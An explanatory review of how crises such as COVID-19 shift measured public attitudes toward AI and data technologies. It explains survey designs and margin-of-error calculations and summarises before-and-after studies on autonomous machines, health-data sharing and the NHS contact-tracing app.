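# How crises shift public attitudes toward AI, and what that means for consent

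## What a crisis can change, and how surveys detect it

Governments and companies learn what the public thinks about artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through surveys. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies from 2011 to 2025 and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys and another 12.4% used experiments within surveys. People's answers can change quickly in a crisis, meaning an emergency, disaster or widely reported failure that suddenly makes a risk prominent to the public. The crisis shift is the change in a measured attitude from before the crisis to during or just after it.

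The shift in attitudes matters because a government under pressure can introduce a system for tracking infections or identifying suspects, cite polls that show public support, and keep the system running after the danger has passed. Whether approval that people gave while frightened still counts is partly a question of ethics and law, but researchers first need to establish whether the crisis changed people's views, which views it changed, and by how much. Much of the best evidence concerns contact-tracing apps, location data and surveillance, which may not involve AI, so it should be applied to AI with care.

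### Three kinds of crisis

In an external emergency, such as COVID-19, something other than AI causes the harm, and a government or company offers AI or data technology as part of the response. The technology has a clear benefit, and people compare using it with illness or a closed school, so there is reason to expect acceptance to rise. A salient failure is a widely reported error, accident or misuse of an AI or automated system, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. Because the technology is the source of the risk, one would expect acceptance to fall.

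Other events fit neither description, because people blame AI for them although nobody has shown that AI was the cause. Suppose a region loses power, and commentators blame an automated control system while engineers are still looking for the fault. Attitudes toward AI may well worsen that week, and a survey would record a real change, but the change would be a reaction to the accusation. If the engineers then find that a corroded cable caused the blackout, the survey does not show how the public responds when AI fails, and an official who tightened AI rules in response to the survey would not have addressed the cause of the blackout.

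An episode can also change type partway through. If a tracing app leaks its users' locations during an epidemic, people react to it both as a remedy and as a failure, and a poll taken that month mixes the two reactions.

There is little evidence on how serious AI disasters affect public opinion. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists the effect of large-scale AI harms on opinion as an open question and suggests nuclear accidents as a possible guide. Studies after Fukushima found that the accident damaged opinion of nuclear technology, and that the effect depended on people's prior beliefs and trust.

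### Trust, acceptance, use and consent

A headline that the public backs a technology can be based on several different questions. Trust is willingness to rely on a system or institution whose conduct one cannot fully check. Acceptance is a survey answer that a given use is allowable, which someone can give without trusting the technology or using it. Stated intention is what people say they will do, which may differ from what they do. Valid consent is informed and voluntary agreement by someone competent to give it, and so makes permissible what would otherwise wrong them.

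Biały and colleagues complain that researchers use "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. They themselves define acceptance as a behavioural willingness to use AI, which is closer to what others would call intention. Anyone comparing two studies of "acceptance" therefore has to check the survey questions in each.

An invented case shows how support, trust, intended use, actual use and consent can differ. After a flood, a city wants an AI system to read phone locations and direct rescue crews. One resident tells a pollster that the city should be allowed to do this, but she does not trust the contractor to delete the data afterwards. She says she will install the app, and means it, but her phone is too old to run it. Meanwhile, the city obtains her location from the phone company under an emergency order, without asking her. She appears in the poll as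 a supporter and likely user but is missing from the download figures, and the system processes her data although she has not consented. If her elected council voted for the order, the policy has collective authorisation, which means that the public has approved it through its institutions. Collective authorisation binds people who did not individually agree, so it is not the same as her consent and needs its own justification.

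The gap between approving of a technology and using it also exists outside invented cities. In April 2020, *Disinclined to Download* (Gavin, 2020) reported a University of Maryland and Washington Post poll in which most Americans were either unable or unwilling to use a smartphone app to track COVID-19. A question about whether such apps should exist would have missed both obstacles. Dreksler and colleagues likewise note that support for a use of AI does not directly indicate an intention to use it oneself. In the 189 public opinion studies they drew from a database of AI surveys, 88% of the questions concerned what people know or believe, and only 7% concerned behaviour.

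### What each survey design can show

A single poll can compare groups, but it describes opinion only on the days of the interviews. In late April 2020, KFF (2020), a US health policy research organisation, found the public divided on downloading contact-tracing apps. Among adults under 30, 53% said they would download one to share contact information with health officials, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. The poll could not show whether the pandemic had raised or lowered that willingness, because pollsters had no reason to ask about a COVID-19 app in 2019.

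Surveys about crisis technology often have no baseline because nobody asked the question before the crisis. Asking people to recall their earlier view is a poor substitute, since memory tends to drift toward present opinion. Repeating the question later helps only partly. If support falls from 60% in the first month to 50% in the sixth, we can't tell from those two figures whether opinion is returning to its pre-crisis level or dropping below it.

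In a repeated cross-section, researchers ask a new sample the same questions each time. A series that is already running when a crisis begins can capture changes as they happen. In KFF's tracking poll, the share of Americans who said the coronavirus had disrupted their lives at least some rose from 40% in mid-March 2020 to 72% at the end of the month and 84% in late April. Few people would dispute the cause of that rise, but changes in attitudes to AI are harder to explain. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, cite a survey question on which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. They link the rise to more capable systems, more publicity and more personal exposure, but all three grew over the same eight months, and two surveys are not enough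 to separate their effects. A comparison group, such as people in a region the event did not affect, can help.

Surveys that draw a fresh sample each time also cannot show which people changed their minds. *COVID-19 Contact Tracing and Privacy* (2020), which followed opinion on tracing apps through repeated surveys, found that privacy preferences were roughly stable across the population. Yet the group who had not installed an app could appear to grow more protective of their privacy even if nobody changed their mind, because less protective people had left the group by installing one.

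A panel survey avoids this problem by asking the same people the same questions each time, so researchers can see whose views changed and in which direction. But some members drop out, often the less interested ones, and those who stay may think harder about a subject because they expect to be asked about it again. A panel also can't prove that a crisis caused a change, because its members lived through everything else that happened between the interviews.

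Only a survey experiment tests cause directly. Researchers randomly assign people to different texts or questions, so any difference in the answers beyond chance comes from the material. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed 815 US participants who answered questions before and after reading about AI. Four sets of articles described language models or recommendation systems in either human-like or plain terms. A fifth set, read by 97 people, warned of catastrophic risk. The human-like wording made no substantial difference, but the warnings shifted views substantially. Alarming material can therefore move opinion within a single session, which averaged 38 minutes in this study. However, reading a warning for pay is very different from living through a disaster, and the researchers measured the effect immediately, so their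 result doesn't show how long it lasts.

### Telling a shift from chance

Even with a good baseline, two samples will differ by luck. The standard error of the difference between two percentages measures how much. Writing p₁ and p₂ for the two results as proportions, and n₁ and n₂ for the sample sizes:

**SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]**

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error. In an invented example, 50% of 1,000 people accept police use of facial recognition before an attack, and 54% of another 1,000 accept it afterwards. The standard error of the difference is √(0.50 × 0.50/1,000 + 0.54 × 0.46/1,000), or about 0.0223, and the margin is 4.4 percentage points. The observed rise of 4 points is therefore compatible with anything from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 8.4.

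*The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls* (Franklin, 2002) gives a real example of almost the same size. Approval of President George W. Bush fell from 36% to 32% between two polls of about 1,000 people in early 2007. The drop was larger than each poll's margin of error, 3.1 points, but smaller than the margin for the change, 4.15 points, so it could have been sampling error. When two polls have equal margins, the margin for the difference is about 1.41 times as large.

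Small samples can also miss real shifts. If acceptance truly rose from 50% to 54%, researchers would need about 2,450 people in each survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Finding "no significant change" between two polls of ordinary size is therefore weak evidence that a crisis had no effect.

Pollsters give extra weight to respondents from groups that are underrepresented in the sample, which reduces bias but widens the margin of error further. *MoE Machine*, an online calculator from the polling firm Langer Research, gives an example with a design effect (the factor by which weighting inflates the variance) of 1.5. In that case, 1,000 interviews are only as precise as 667 unweighted ones, and the margin for a single percentage grows from 3.1 points to 3.8. If both facial recognition polls had the same design effect, the margin for the change between them would grow from 4.4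 points to 5.4.

The formula assumes two independent samples, so it does not apply to a panel, where the margin depends on how many people switched sides. The BMJ's *Differences between percentages and paired alternatives* gives the method for paired answers. Suppose the same 1,000 people answer both surveys, and 60 move toward acceptance while 20 move away. The net change is again 4 points, but the margin is only 1.7 points, so the rise is clear. If 240 move toward acceptance and 200 move away, the totals are the same, but the margin is 4.1 points and the rise is not clear. Two separate samples would look the same in both cases, but the panel shows that 440 people changed their answer in the second. Some of that switching is careless answering, and some may be attitude volatility, which is how far and how fast an attitude moves over time, beyond sampling error.

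One remedy is to wait for more polls. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* advises that a series moving in one direction is better evidence than any two readings, and that a startling result should be confirmed by other surveys before anyone relies on it. A more basic limit is that a margin of error requires a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 18% of the AI surveys they could classify used one. In the others, a reported margin leaves out any error caused by who volunteered to answer.

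### Why wording matters so much for AI

These calculations don't cover the effect of the question itself. Pew Research Center (1996) tried to explain why two polls with similar wording and methods, taken at about the same time, disagreed over whether support for the US president had fallen sharply. It suggested that small differences in method produce large differences in results when people are unsure what they think. Many people are unsure what they think about AI, so polls about it could differ for the same reason.

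Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested how a system's name affects what people think of it. In their first experiment, 397 people each rated a system under one of ten names, including "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "computer program" and "robot". In their second, 622 people read about a worker called Chris who received a task or a performance evaluation from a decision-maker, and the researchers varied the term for the decision-maker. The name alone affected how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it. Langer and colleagues reason that participants in such studies rely on the name because they know little else about the system.

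Changing the name of a technology does not always change survey answers. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* describes a US experiment on whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" should be carefully managed, in which the choice of term made no difference to the answers. It is easy to agree that anything should be carefully managed. It is harder to decide whether a particular system would judge Chris well, and a single word can change people's answers to that question.

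Adding a reason to a survey question can change answers more than changing a name does. When KFF told respondents that tracing apps could help people return to work and businesses reopen, willingness to use one rose to 66% within a single interview. If a pollster left that argument out of one survey and included it in the next, the difference would look like a shift caused by the crisis. Arguments also affect views on policy. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found in an experiment with 2,142 Americans that positive messages about AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulation.

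A crisis may also change what people picture when they hear "AI". For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the research company Second Raven asked 500 US adults in October 2025 whether products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking about. Agreement was 62% among those who had considered only effects on individuals and 31% among the 36% who had also considered effects on society. If a scandal raised that 36% to 60%, and each group kept answering as before, overall agreement would drop from about 51% to 43%, even if nobody had learned anything new about the products they use. This assumes that people who start thinking about society would answer like those who already do, which a single survey cannot establish.

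## Surveys before and after COVID-19 began

Few surveys about pandemic technology have a pre-pandemic baseline, but some research teams had asked relevant questions in 2018, 2019 or the first weeks of 2020 and could repeat them once the virus had spread. One team asked about machines that run on AI, and the others asked about personal data, which the recipient may or may not process with AI. The changes in the answers were mixed, and acceptance fell on several questions.

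### Support for autonomous machines in 2018 and 2020

In *COVID-19 and public support for autonomous technologies*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2022) tested whether US public support for autonomous machines rose during the pandemic. There were good reasons to expect that it would, since a driverless taxi has no driver to infect the passenger and a surgical robot cannot catch a virus from a patient. Companies seemed to agree, as 68% of US businesses in one survey said they had increased their investment in automation during the pandemic. As part of a national election survey, the researchers asked the same questions of 1,000 US adults in autumn 2018 and a different 1,000 in autumn 2020. Respondents rated four technologies from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive). The table shows the share who were somewhat or very supportive. The last column divides each change by its standard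 error, using the formula for two independent samples.

| Technology | 2018 | 2020 | Change (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | 47.7% | 49.9% | +2.2 | 1.0 |
| Autonomous surgery | 45.3% | 38.05% | −7.25 | −3.3 |
| Autonomous weapons | 40.7% | 31% | −9.7 | −4.5 |
| Autonomous cyber defence | 57.6% | 47.3% | −10.3 | −4.6 |

A z beyond 1.96 in either direction means that the change exceeds its 95% margin of error. For vehicles, the standard error is 0.0223, so a change of 0.022 gives a z of about 1.0. The 95% margin is 4.4 points, which makes the result compatible with anything from a fall of 2.2 points to a rise of 6.6. The survey therefore found no clear rise in support for self-driving cars, but it can't rule out a modest one. For cyber defence, the standard error is 0.0222 and the z is 4.6, which puts the fall somewhere between 5.9 and 14.7 points. (Elsewhere in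 the paper the cyber figures are 59% and 48%, a discrepancy too small to matter.)

These calculations assume simple random sampling, but the polling firm YouGov draws its respondents from people who have signed up to take surveys online. With a design effect of 1.5, the two z values would fall to about 0.8 and 3.8, which would not change the conclusions.

The cause of the falls is less clear. Horowitz and colleagues argue that none of the four technologies changed in a way the public would have noticed between the surveys, and that news of self-driving car crashes appeared both before and after 2018. They suggest that the pandemic may have made many people more cautious about technological solutions. But the largest fall was for cyber defence, which they acknowledge has little effect on anyone's risk of catching COVID-19. If the pandemic changed attitudes by making human contact dangerous,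 opinion on cyber defence should hardly have changed.

Alternatively, Americans may have been growing warier of autonomous systems in general, for reasons that had little to do with the virus. If support for every autonomous technology would have dropped by about ten points without the pandemic, then the pandemic could have substantially boosted support for self-driving cars, even though that support stayed flat. The two surveys cannot show which explanation is right because they have no comparison group unaffected by the pandemic.

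Some subgroup results also suggest causes other than infection. In 2018, people in the ten leading car-manufacturing states were more supportive of autonomous vehicles than people elsewhere, but in 2020 they were less supportive. Horowitz and colleagues speculate that these respondents had come to see automation as a threat to local jobs, though they warn that the sample is too small for a meaningful analysis.

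### The exception for surgery

Support for autonomous surgery did not fall among people who knew someone who had died of COVID-19. They gave it an average score of 2.51 in 2020, compared with 2.35 among everyone else that year and 2.48 for the whole sample in 2018. Horowitz and colleagues treat knowing someone who died as a rough indicator of contact with the hospital system during the pandemic. They reason that such people would more readily see the benefit of an operation that exposes neither patient nor staff to infection. They hypothesized that support for surgery would fall except in this group, so the pattern is more credible than one found by searching through subgroups.

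Even so, this is a correlation. People who had lost a friend or relative by autumn 2020 may have been more likely to live in a badly hit city, work in health care or have many older relatives, and any of these could be linked to a different view of surgery. Horowitz and colleagues still found the correlation, which they describe as a 19% greater likelihood of support, after adjusting for education, income, party and experience with AI, among other things, but they could adjust only for what the survey measured.

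There is also no 2018 score for this group, because the 2020 respondents were new. They may have held the same view before the pandemic. Their score of 2.51 is barely above the 2018 average, so it is better evidence that support among them did not decline than that it grew.

### Health data in Germany

*Individual acceptance of using health data for private and public benefit* (Gerdon, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2021) reports on a survey conducted in Germany in July 2019 and repeated in spring 2020, with 3,502 respondents in total. Both surveys asked people to judge short invented scenarios in which an organisation used personal data for various purposes, including preventing the spread of a virus. Acceptance of using health data to fight an outbreak rose notably between the two surveys, while acceptance in several other scenarios barely changed.

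Gerdon's (2024) dissertation, *Challenges of Data-Driven Technologies for Social Inequality and Privacy*, reprints the study and details its design. The scenarios varied the type of data, who received it and what they used it for. The researchers compared a sample of 1,401 people from 2019 with another of 970 from 2020, and also followed 627 people who answered both times. Only 203 members of this panel had read a scenario about health data, so its estimate is much less precise than readers might expect from the total of 3,502.

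The researchers analysed the results with a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. Writing H for the share who accept a health scenario and O for the share who accept the others:

**Estimated effect = (H₂₀₂₀ − H₂₀₁₉) − (O₂₀₂₀ − O₂₀₁₉)**

Suppose, with invented figures, that acceptance rose from 45% to 60% for health scenarios and from 40% to 42% for the rest. The estimated effect of the pandemic is then 15 points minus 2, or 13 points. Subtracting the 2 points removes the effect of anything that made people more accepting of data use in general, such as growing familiarity with smartphones. The American survey of autonomous machines did not allow a similar subtraction with confidence, because the pandemic might have affected attitudes to all four technologies.

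The method assumes that, without the pandemic, acceptance would have moved by the same amount in both groups of scenarios. A scandal over location data in early 2020, for example, would have broken that assumption. The pandemic may also have affected acceptance of the comparison scenarios, since Germans were then debating whether an app should trace people's contacts. If that debate changed attitudes to other uses of data, the estimate would be too high or too low, depending on the direction of the change.

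### Why acceptance rose for one use and not others

The German result fits a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, developed by Helen Nissenbaum, who co-wrote the study. On this theory, people find a particular flow of data appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting, so their willingness to share data varies and no type of data is sensitive in every setting. *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit* (Gerdon, 2024) lists the five features that describe a flow: the type of data, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the conditions of the transfer. For example, a patient may gladly tell a doctor about an illness but be outraged if an employer asks for the same information, because the recipient is different.

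The theory accounts for purpose through the setting, not as one of the five features. Health care exists to treat and prevent disease, so using medical records to fight an epidemic fits the aims of that setting in a way that using them to sell insurance does not. In 2020 the need to control an epidemic became obvious, and acceptance of the data flow that served this need rose. The theory also explains why people may object to function creep, the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond the one first announced, even when the same organisation holds the same data throughout.

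A simpler explanation is that people accept whatever seems useful at the time. Both explanations predict that acceptance would rise for fighting an outbreak and stay flat elsewhere, so the German result is consistent with either. A better test would be a use that helps against the disease but breaks an established norm, such as sending employees' test results to their managers. If acceptance depends on usefulness, it should rise for that use too. Under either explanation, a poll showing increased support for sharing medical records to stop an epidemic does not give a government evidence of support for letting the police access location data.

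Gerdon later ran a related experiment in Germany, Spain and the UK, in December 2022 and again in May 2023. It used different scenarios, so it does not extend the 2019 series. In Germany and Spain, respondents found the use of health data more appropriate than the use of energy, location or social media data, while in the UK they rated health and energy data about equally. This is consistent with a lasting effect of the pandemic, but people might have ranked health data first in 2018 as well. Among the 1,110 people who answered both times, average ratings changed little overall. In the UK, however, people became less accepting of company researchers using health data and more accepting of university researchers using it, changes that an average across all recipients would have hidden.

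### Acceptance that fell in the United States

*Ctrl-Shift* (Goetzen, Dooley and Redmiles, 2021) found one case in which Americans' acceptance of government surveillance fell after COVID-19 began. It should have risen if a crisis made people more willing to share data with anyone who promised to protect them. The researchers took four questions that Pew Research Center had asked in June 2019 and repeated them in May and June 2020 and in June 2021, for a total of 6,676 responses. Each question described a use of data and asked whether it was acceptable, and none mentioned COVID-19.

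The results are odds ratios, adjusted for differences in age, gender, race, education and politics. The odds of acceptance are the share who accept divided by the share who do not, and the ratio compares the odds in two years. A ratio of 1 means no change. If 50% accepted something in 2019, a ratio of 0.78 would mean that about 44% accepted it in the later year, and a ratio of 2.18 would mean that about 69% did.

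| Use of data | 2020 against 2019 | 2021 against 2020 | 2021 against 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government collects data on all Americans to spot possible terrorists | 0.78* | 0.91 | 0.68* |
| DNA-testing companies share customers' data with police to solve crimes | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.81* |
| Fitness app shares users' data with heart disease researchers | 1.26* | 0.99 | 1.25* |
| Social media company scans posts for signs of depression to offer help | 2.18* | 0.95 | 2.04* |

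*\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

Acceptance rose for the two health-related uses and fell, at once or gradually, for the two security-related ones. This roughly fits the theory of contextual integrity, and it counts against the idea that the pandemic made Americans more willing to hand over data of every kind.

However, the comparison has a serious weakness. The 2019 answers came from Pew's panel, while the 2020 and 2021 answers came from a panel run by Cint, which recruits partly through online advertisements and frequent flyer programmes. Every significant year-to-year change in the four items occurred between 2019 and 2020, when the panel changed, and none occurred between 2020 and 2021, when it stayed the same. Adjusting for age or education does not remove the problem, because people who join a panel through an online advertisement may be more relaxed about social media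 companies than other people of the same age and education. Goetzen and colleagues acknowledge that the switch may have affected their results. A more relaxed attitude to data among Cint's panel can't be the whole explanation, because it would have pushed all four items upward, but a panel that was at ease with technology and suspicious of the government could produce much the same pattern.

The second survey, in 2020, coincided with both the pandemic and nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The protests could easily have affected what people thought about giving data to the authorities, and Goetzen and colleagues make no causal claim. They also report that Republicans, who had been more accepting than Democrats of data collection against terrorism in 2019 and 2020, were less accepting in 2021, after a Democrat had become president. That reversal needs checking, because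 in the paper's breakdown by social group, the 2021 figures for the terrorism question are identical in every row to those for the depression question, which suggests that someone copied one column over the other.

### Stable totals and a change among African Americans

*Changing US Support for Public Health Data Use* (Schmit, Larson and colleagues, 2024) has a baseline much closer to the start of the pandemic. The researchers surveyed 504 Americans in February 2020, shortly before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and 869 others in November. Each participant saw 12 pairs of scenarios and chose the one in each pair that they felt more comfortable with. The scenarios varied in who used identifiable data, where it came from and why it was used. The researchers used these choices to calculate a score for each feature. In both months, public health and research were the most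 popular purposes and profit was the least popular. Some scores changed. For example, health data became relatively less acceptable as a source.

The method measures which scenarios people prefer, not how acceptable they find them. Scores within each category, such as purpose, add up to zero, so one can rise only if another falls. If everyone had become equally more comfortable with every use of data, they would have kept choosing the same scenarios, and the scores would not have changed. The results therefore can't rule out a general rise in acceptance. A selective rise like the one in Germany could have shown up in the scores, but none did, perhaps because public health already scored near the top in February.

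Support was stable overall but fell sharply among African American participants. Their score for research fell from 48.4 to −5.8, and their score for promoting public health fell from 35.2 to 0.7. Their general concern about privacy, which the survey measured separately, did not change. Schmit and colleagues suggest that the police killings of 2020, the unequal toll of COVID-19 and the history of medical abuse may together have damaged trust in researchers and health officials. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the groups were small, with 77 African American participants in February and 118 in November, and different people answered each time. But a government that looked only at the national result would have missed the fall and concluded that support for public health data was intact.

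Differences between the parties were smaller. In November, research scored 43.6 among Democrats and 33.5 among Republicans, identifying criminal activity scored −15.5 and −4.5, and businesses as users of data scored −33.5 and −12.4. Both parties still preferred public health and research to the other purposes. Schmit and colleagues asked about party only in November, so these figures cannot show whether the pandemic narrowed or widened the differences between the parties.

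### A survey without a baseline

A Chinese study of hospital robots shows how much the comparison depends on the earlier measurement. In *Public Perception and Reception of Robotic Applications in Public Health Emergencies*, Jiang and Cheng (2021) surveyed 1,667 people in November 2020 about robots that disinfected wards, took temperatures and delivered meals during the pandemic. Of those surveyed, 84.9% agreed that robots could be of great assistance in future, and 70.8% disagreed that they would rather be unattended than have a robot around. Medical workers, whose jobs the robots might seem to threaten, were the most favourable occupational group.

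Jiang and Cheng write that such research should ideally cover the periods before, during and after the outbreak, but that the urgency of the pandemic led them to leave out the period before it. They link the positive answers partly to the prominent role robots had played and partly to a public that was already friendly to technology. Without answers from before the outbreak, nobody can say how much each contributed.

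The sample also limits the findings, because respondents passed the questionnaire on to people they knew, and 93.6% of participants had a degree or were studying for one. The results describe educated Chinese people who were willing to answer questions about robots. They also can't be compared directly with the American results on surgery, because it is much easier to approve of a machine that disinfects a room than of one that operates on a patient.

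### Other emergencies

None of these before-and-after studies covers a war or a natural disaster, and only Horowitz and colleagues asked specifically about autonomous systems that rely on AI. They called for a third survey once people were thinking less about the pandemic, to see whether any of the changes lasted. The nearest parallel from another kind of emergency is the change in American attitudes toward surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to the research that Goetzen and colleagues review, Americans became much more willing to give up privacy and civil liberties for security, then returned to roughly their earlier views.

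## How long the shifts last

A rebound like the one after 11 September matters for any system that a government introduces in an emergency, because the system may still be running after public approval has gone. Researchers have to keep asking the same question as the crisis wears on to detect a rebound. Several teams did this during the pandemic, and the records on terrorism and nuclear power go back much further. These series cover contact-tracing apps, personal data, civil liberties and reactors, but none follows an AI system.

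### Support for the NHS COVID-19 app

The National Health Service launched its COVID-19 app in England and Wales on 24 September 2020. The app used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other and alerted users if someone they had been near later reported a positive test. In *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App*, Exley, Boadu and colleagues (2026) surveyed a panel of smartphone users eight times over the next 15 months. Each time, people rated their support for the app from 1 (not at all supportive) to 5 (completely supportive). The panel began with 2,023 members, and the researchers recruited another 1,198 for the sixth survey.

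| Survey | Situation | Supportive | Unsupportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Local restrictions | 56% | 16% |
| November 2020 | Second lockdown in England | 40% | 28% |
| Around New Year 2021 | Restrictions tighten, third lockdown begins | 42% | 28% |
| February 2021 | Third lockdown | 44% | 27% |
| March 2021 | Restrictions begin to ease | 39% (or 35%) | 25% (or 34%) |
| July 2021 | Most remaining restrictions about to end | 32% | 37% |
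| September 2021 | No legal limits on social contact | 29% | 41% |
| Late November to mid-December 2021 | Omicron variant arrives | 29% | 41% |

The paper gives conflicting figures for March 2021. Its table of results by survey shows 39% support, but its abstract gives 35%, which matches the underlying counts (567 of 1,613 people). For the other surveys, the table matches the counts to within rounding, so 35% is probably right. Support was lower in March than in February on either figure.

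More than half of the total decline came in the first month. Support fell by 16 points between October and November 2020, compared with a margin of error of about 3 points for two separate samples of that size. Almost all of the drop was in the share who were completely supportive, which fell from 36% to 21%. The share who were somewhat supportive barely changed.

Support then recovered slightly during the winter, from 40% to 44%, the only recovery in the series. The rise is just larger than the 3.3-point margin for separate samples, but people leaving the panel could also have moved the figure. Support was 42% in the New Year survey and 29% in the last one, although new infections were at their highest in both. Omicron therefore did not bring support back, at least not at first. The final survey began as the first reports of the variant appeared, and the government announced new restrictions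 only on 8 December, five days before the survey closed, so a survey in January 2022 might have found something different.

The researchers formed the groups in the table using latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar answers, and ran it separately on each survey. In the first four surveys, the method put "somewhat" and "completely" supportive people in separate groups and combined the two unsupportive answers. From July 2021, it combined the two supportive answers and separated the two unsupportive ones. The supportive groups taken together always consisted of people who had answered 4 or 5, so the percentages in the table are comparable. Movement between groups is harder to compare, because someone who went from 5 to 4 changed group in November 2020 but not in September 2021.

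More than half of respondents stayed in the same group from each survey to the next. The paper also reports that 38% moved to a less supportive group after the first survey, but this appears to be a share of the completely supportive group, not of all respondents. The percentage is based on 723 people, almost exactly the size of that group in October. About half of those who moved became somewhat supportive, most of the others became ambivalent, and few went straight to opposition.

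Changes in who answered the survey could explain a little of the later decline. By the last survey, 61% of the original panel were still responding. Over a third of the people added in July 2021 lived in Wales, compared with 5% of the original panel, and fewer people in Wales had installed the app. But even if support had been ten points lower in Wales than in England, the extra Welsh respondents would have reduced the July figure by only a little over one point.

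The reasons support fell are less certain. Exley and colleagues mention false alerts soon after the app's launch, a confusing series of restrictions, and the "pingdemic" of July 2021, when rising infections led the app to tell large numbers of people to isolate and the press treated this as a fault. They also suspect mistrust of the government. In October 2020, after adjustment for age, health, income and other differences, the ratio of strong supporters to opponents was about a fifth as high among people with little or no trust in the government's handling of the virus as among more trusting people. In the last survey it was about three-tenths as high. People who trusted the government more were clearly more likely to support the app, but trust rose and fell over the period while support mostly declined, so trust can't fully explain the decline.

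The panel also has no baseline, since its first survey took place three weeks after the launch. The question was ambiguous, so some people may have been judging the idea of a tracing app and others the app on their phone.

### Why people kept an app they no longer supported

App installation hardly changed while support fell by almost half. *One year of digital contact tracing* (Al-Haboubi, Exley and colleagues, 2023) used the first seven surveys of the same project to study who had the app, focusing on the 1,067 people who answered all seven. The share with the app installed stayed between 46.7% and 52.3%. It peaked in November 2020, the month when support had dropped by 16 points.

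People's reasons for installing the app changed, which helps explain the difference. Among those who had it at the start, 59% cited a civic or social responsibility to help stop the virus. Among those who first installed it later, the most common reason was needing to scan a code to enter a venue, such as a pub or restaurant. Only 16% of this later group were completely comfortable storing data in the app, compared with 34% of those who had downloaded it early. Installing the app to get into a restaurant is a kind of agreement, but officials can't infer from it that the person approves of the tracing system.

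Across the last three surveys, 1,604 responses came from supportive people who had the app installed and 901 from ambivalent people who had it. As a rough estimate, at least 36% of the responses from people with the app came from people who did not support it, even without counting any users who opposed it.

People may also keep the app installed without using it. Other research had reported a large drop in installations after 19 July 2021, when England lifted most of its restrictions, but Al-Haboubi and colleagues did not find one. They suggest that some users simply left the app on their phones. Data from the phones are consistent with this. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* counted about 13.5 million active users from December 2020 onwards, but "active" meant only that the phone had the app and an internet connection. Between 71% and 88% of these users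 had Bluetooth tracing switched on, and the share broadly fell over the year. At 71%, nearly four million phones would have counted as active without tracing any contacts.

*Adoption and continued use of mobile contact tracing technology* (2022), a separate three-wave panel survey, found that continued use was linked to a belief that the evidence was transparent, while trust in government was key to adoption in the final wave. So some of those who kept the app were probably making a judgement, not just acting out of inertia. But a government that reviewed the NHS app by counting installations would have seen steady backing from about half of smartphone users and missed the fall in support.

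### Which kinds of data use lost support in Germany

In Germany, acceptance of some measures fell sharply, while acceptance of others rose and fell with the epidemic. *Psychological factors shaping public responses to COVID-19 digital contact tracing technologies* (Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of four separate samples, 4,357 people in all, between March and November 2020. In late March, 68% found it acceptable for the government to access people's medical records to limit the spread of the virus. The share fell in every later survey and was 35% in November, even though infections were rising and a new lockdown had begun. Acceptance of collecting location data followed the same pattern.

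Acceptance of collecting data about people's contacts, by contrast, was 49% in March, fell over the next two surveys, and rose back to 45% in November. With samples averaging about 1,090 people, the 4-point difference is within the margin of error, so acceptance in November may have been as high as in March.

Fear alone does not explain this. In November, people again saw the virus as a severe threat to the population, so fear should have made them more willing to accept access to medical records as well. Kozyreva and colleagues suggest that people had learned to distinguish measures they considered appropriate from ones they had accepted in the initial shock. Access to medical records may also have come to seem unnecessary. In June, Germany had launched its Corona-Warn-App, which stored contact data on the user's own phone. Anyone who thought the app was enough had less reason to let the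 government read medical files.

The result also bears on the earlier German study in which Gerdon and colleagues found that acceptance of using health data against an outbreak rose between July 2019 and spring 2020. Their second survey was near the start of the pandemic, when acceptance of access to medical records was close to its highest. The questions were different, so the two series can't be joined, but the rise in the German study may well have faded by the end of 2020.

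Early answers about hypothetical apps were a poor guide to what people did later. In March and April, 55% to 64% of respondents found each proposed tracking scheme acceptable, including one with harsh, compulsory features. In the autumn surveys, 36% and then 41% said they had downloaded the real app, and about 30% thought it should be mandatory.

### Five kinds of app in two countries

*52 Weeks Later* (2023) compared Germany with the United States in three rounds of surveys. Each round surveyed about 1,000 new people in each country, for a total of 6,124. The German rounds took place in June 2020, November 2020 and May 2021, and the American ones in July 2020, December 2020 and June 2021. Every participant read short descriptions of ten invented apps, two for each of five purposes, and rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to use each one. The table shows the percentage of ratings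 above the midpoint.

| Purpose of app | Germany, rounds 1, 2, 3 | United States, rounds 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact tracing | 37, 31, 34 | 32, 32, 29 |
| Symptom checking | 32, 23, 28 | 29, 31, 27 |
| Information | 30, 23, 27 | 26, 28, 25 |
| Quarantine enforcement | 27, 20, 26 | 25, 26, 24 |
| Health certificate | 26, 21, 31 | 27, 27, 26 |

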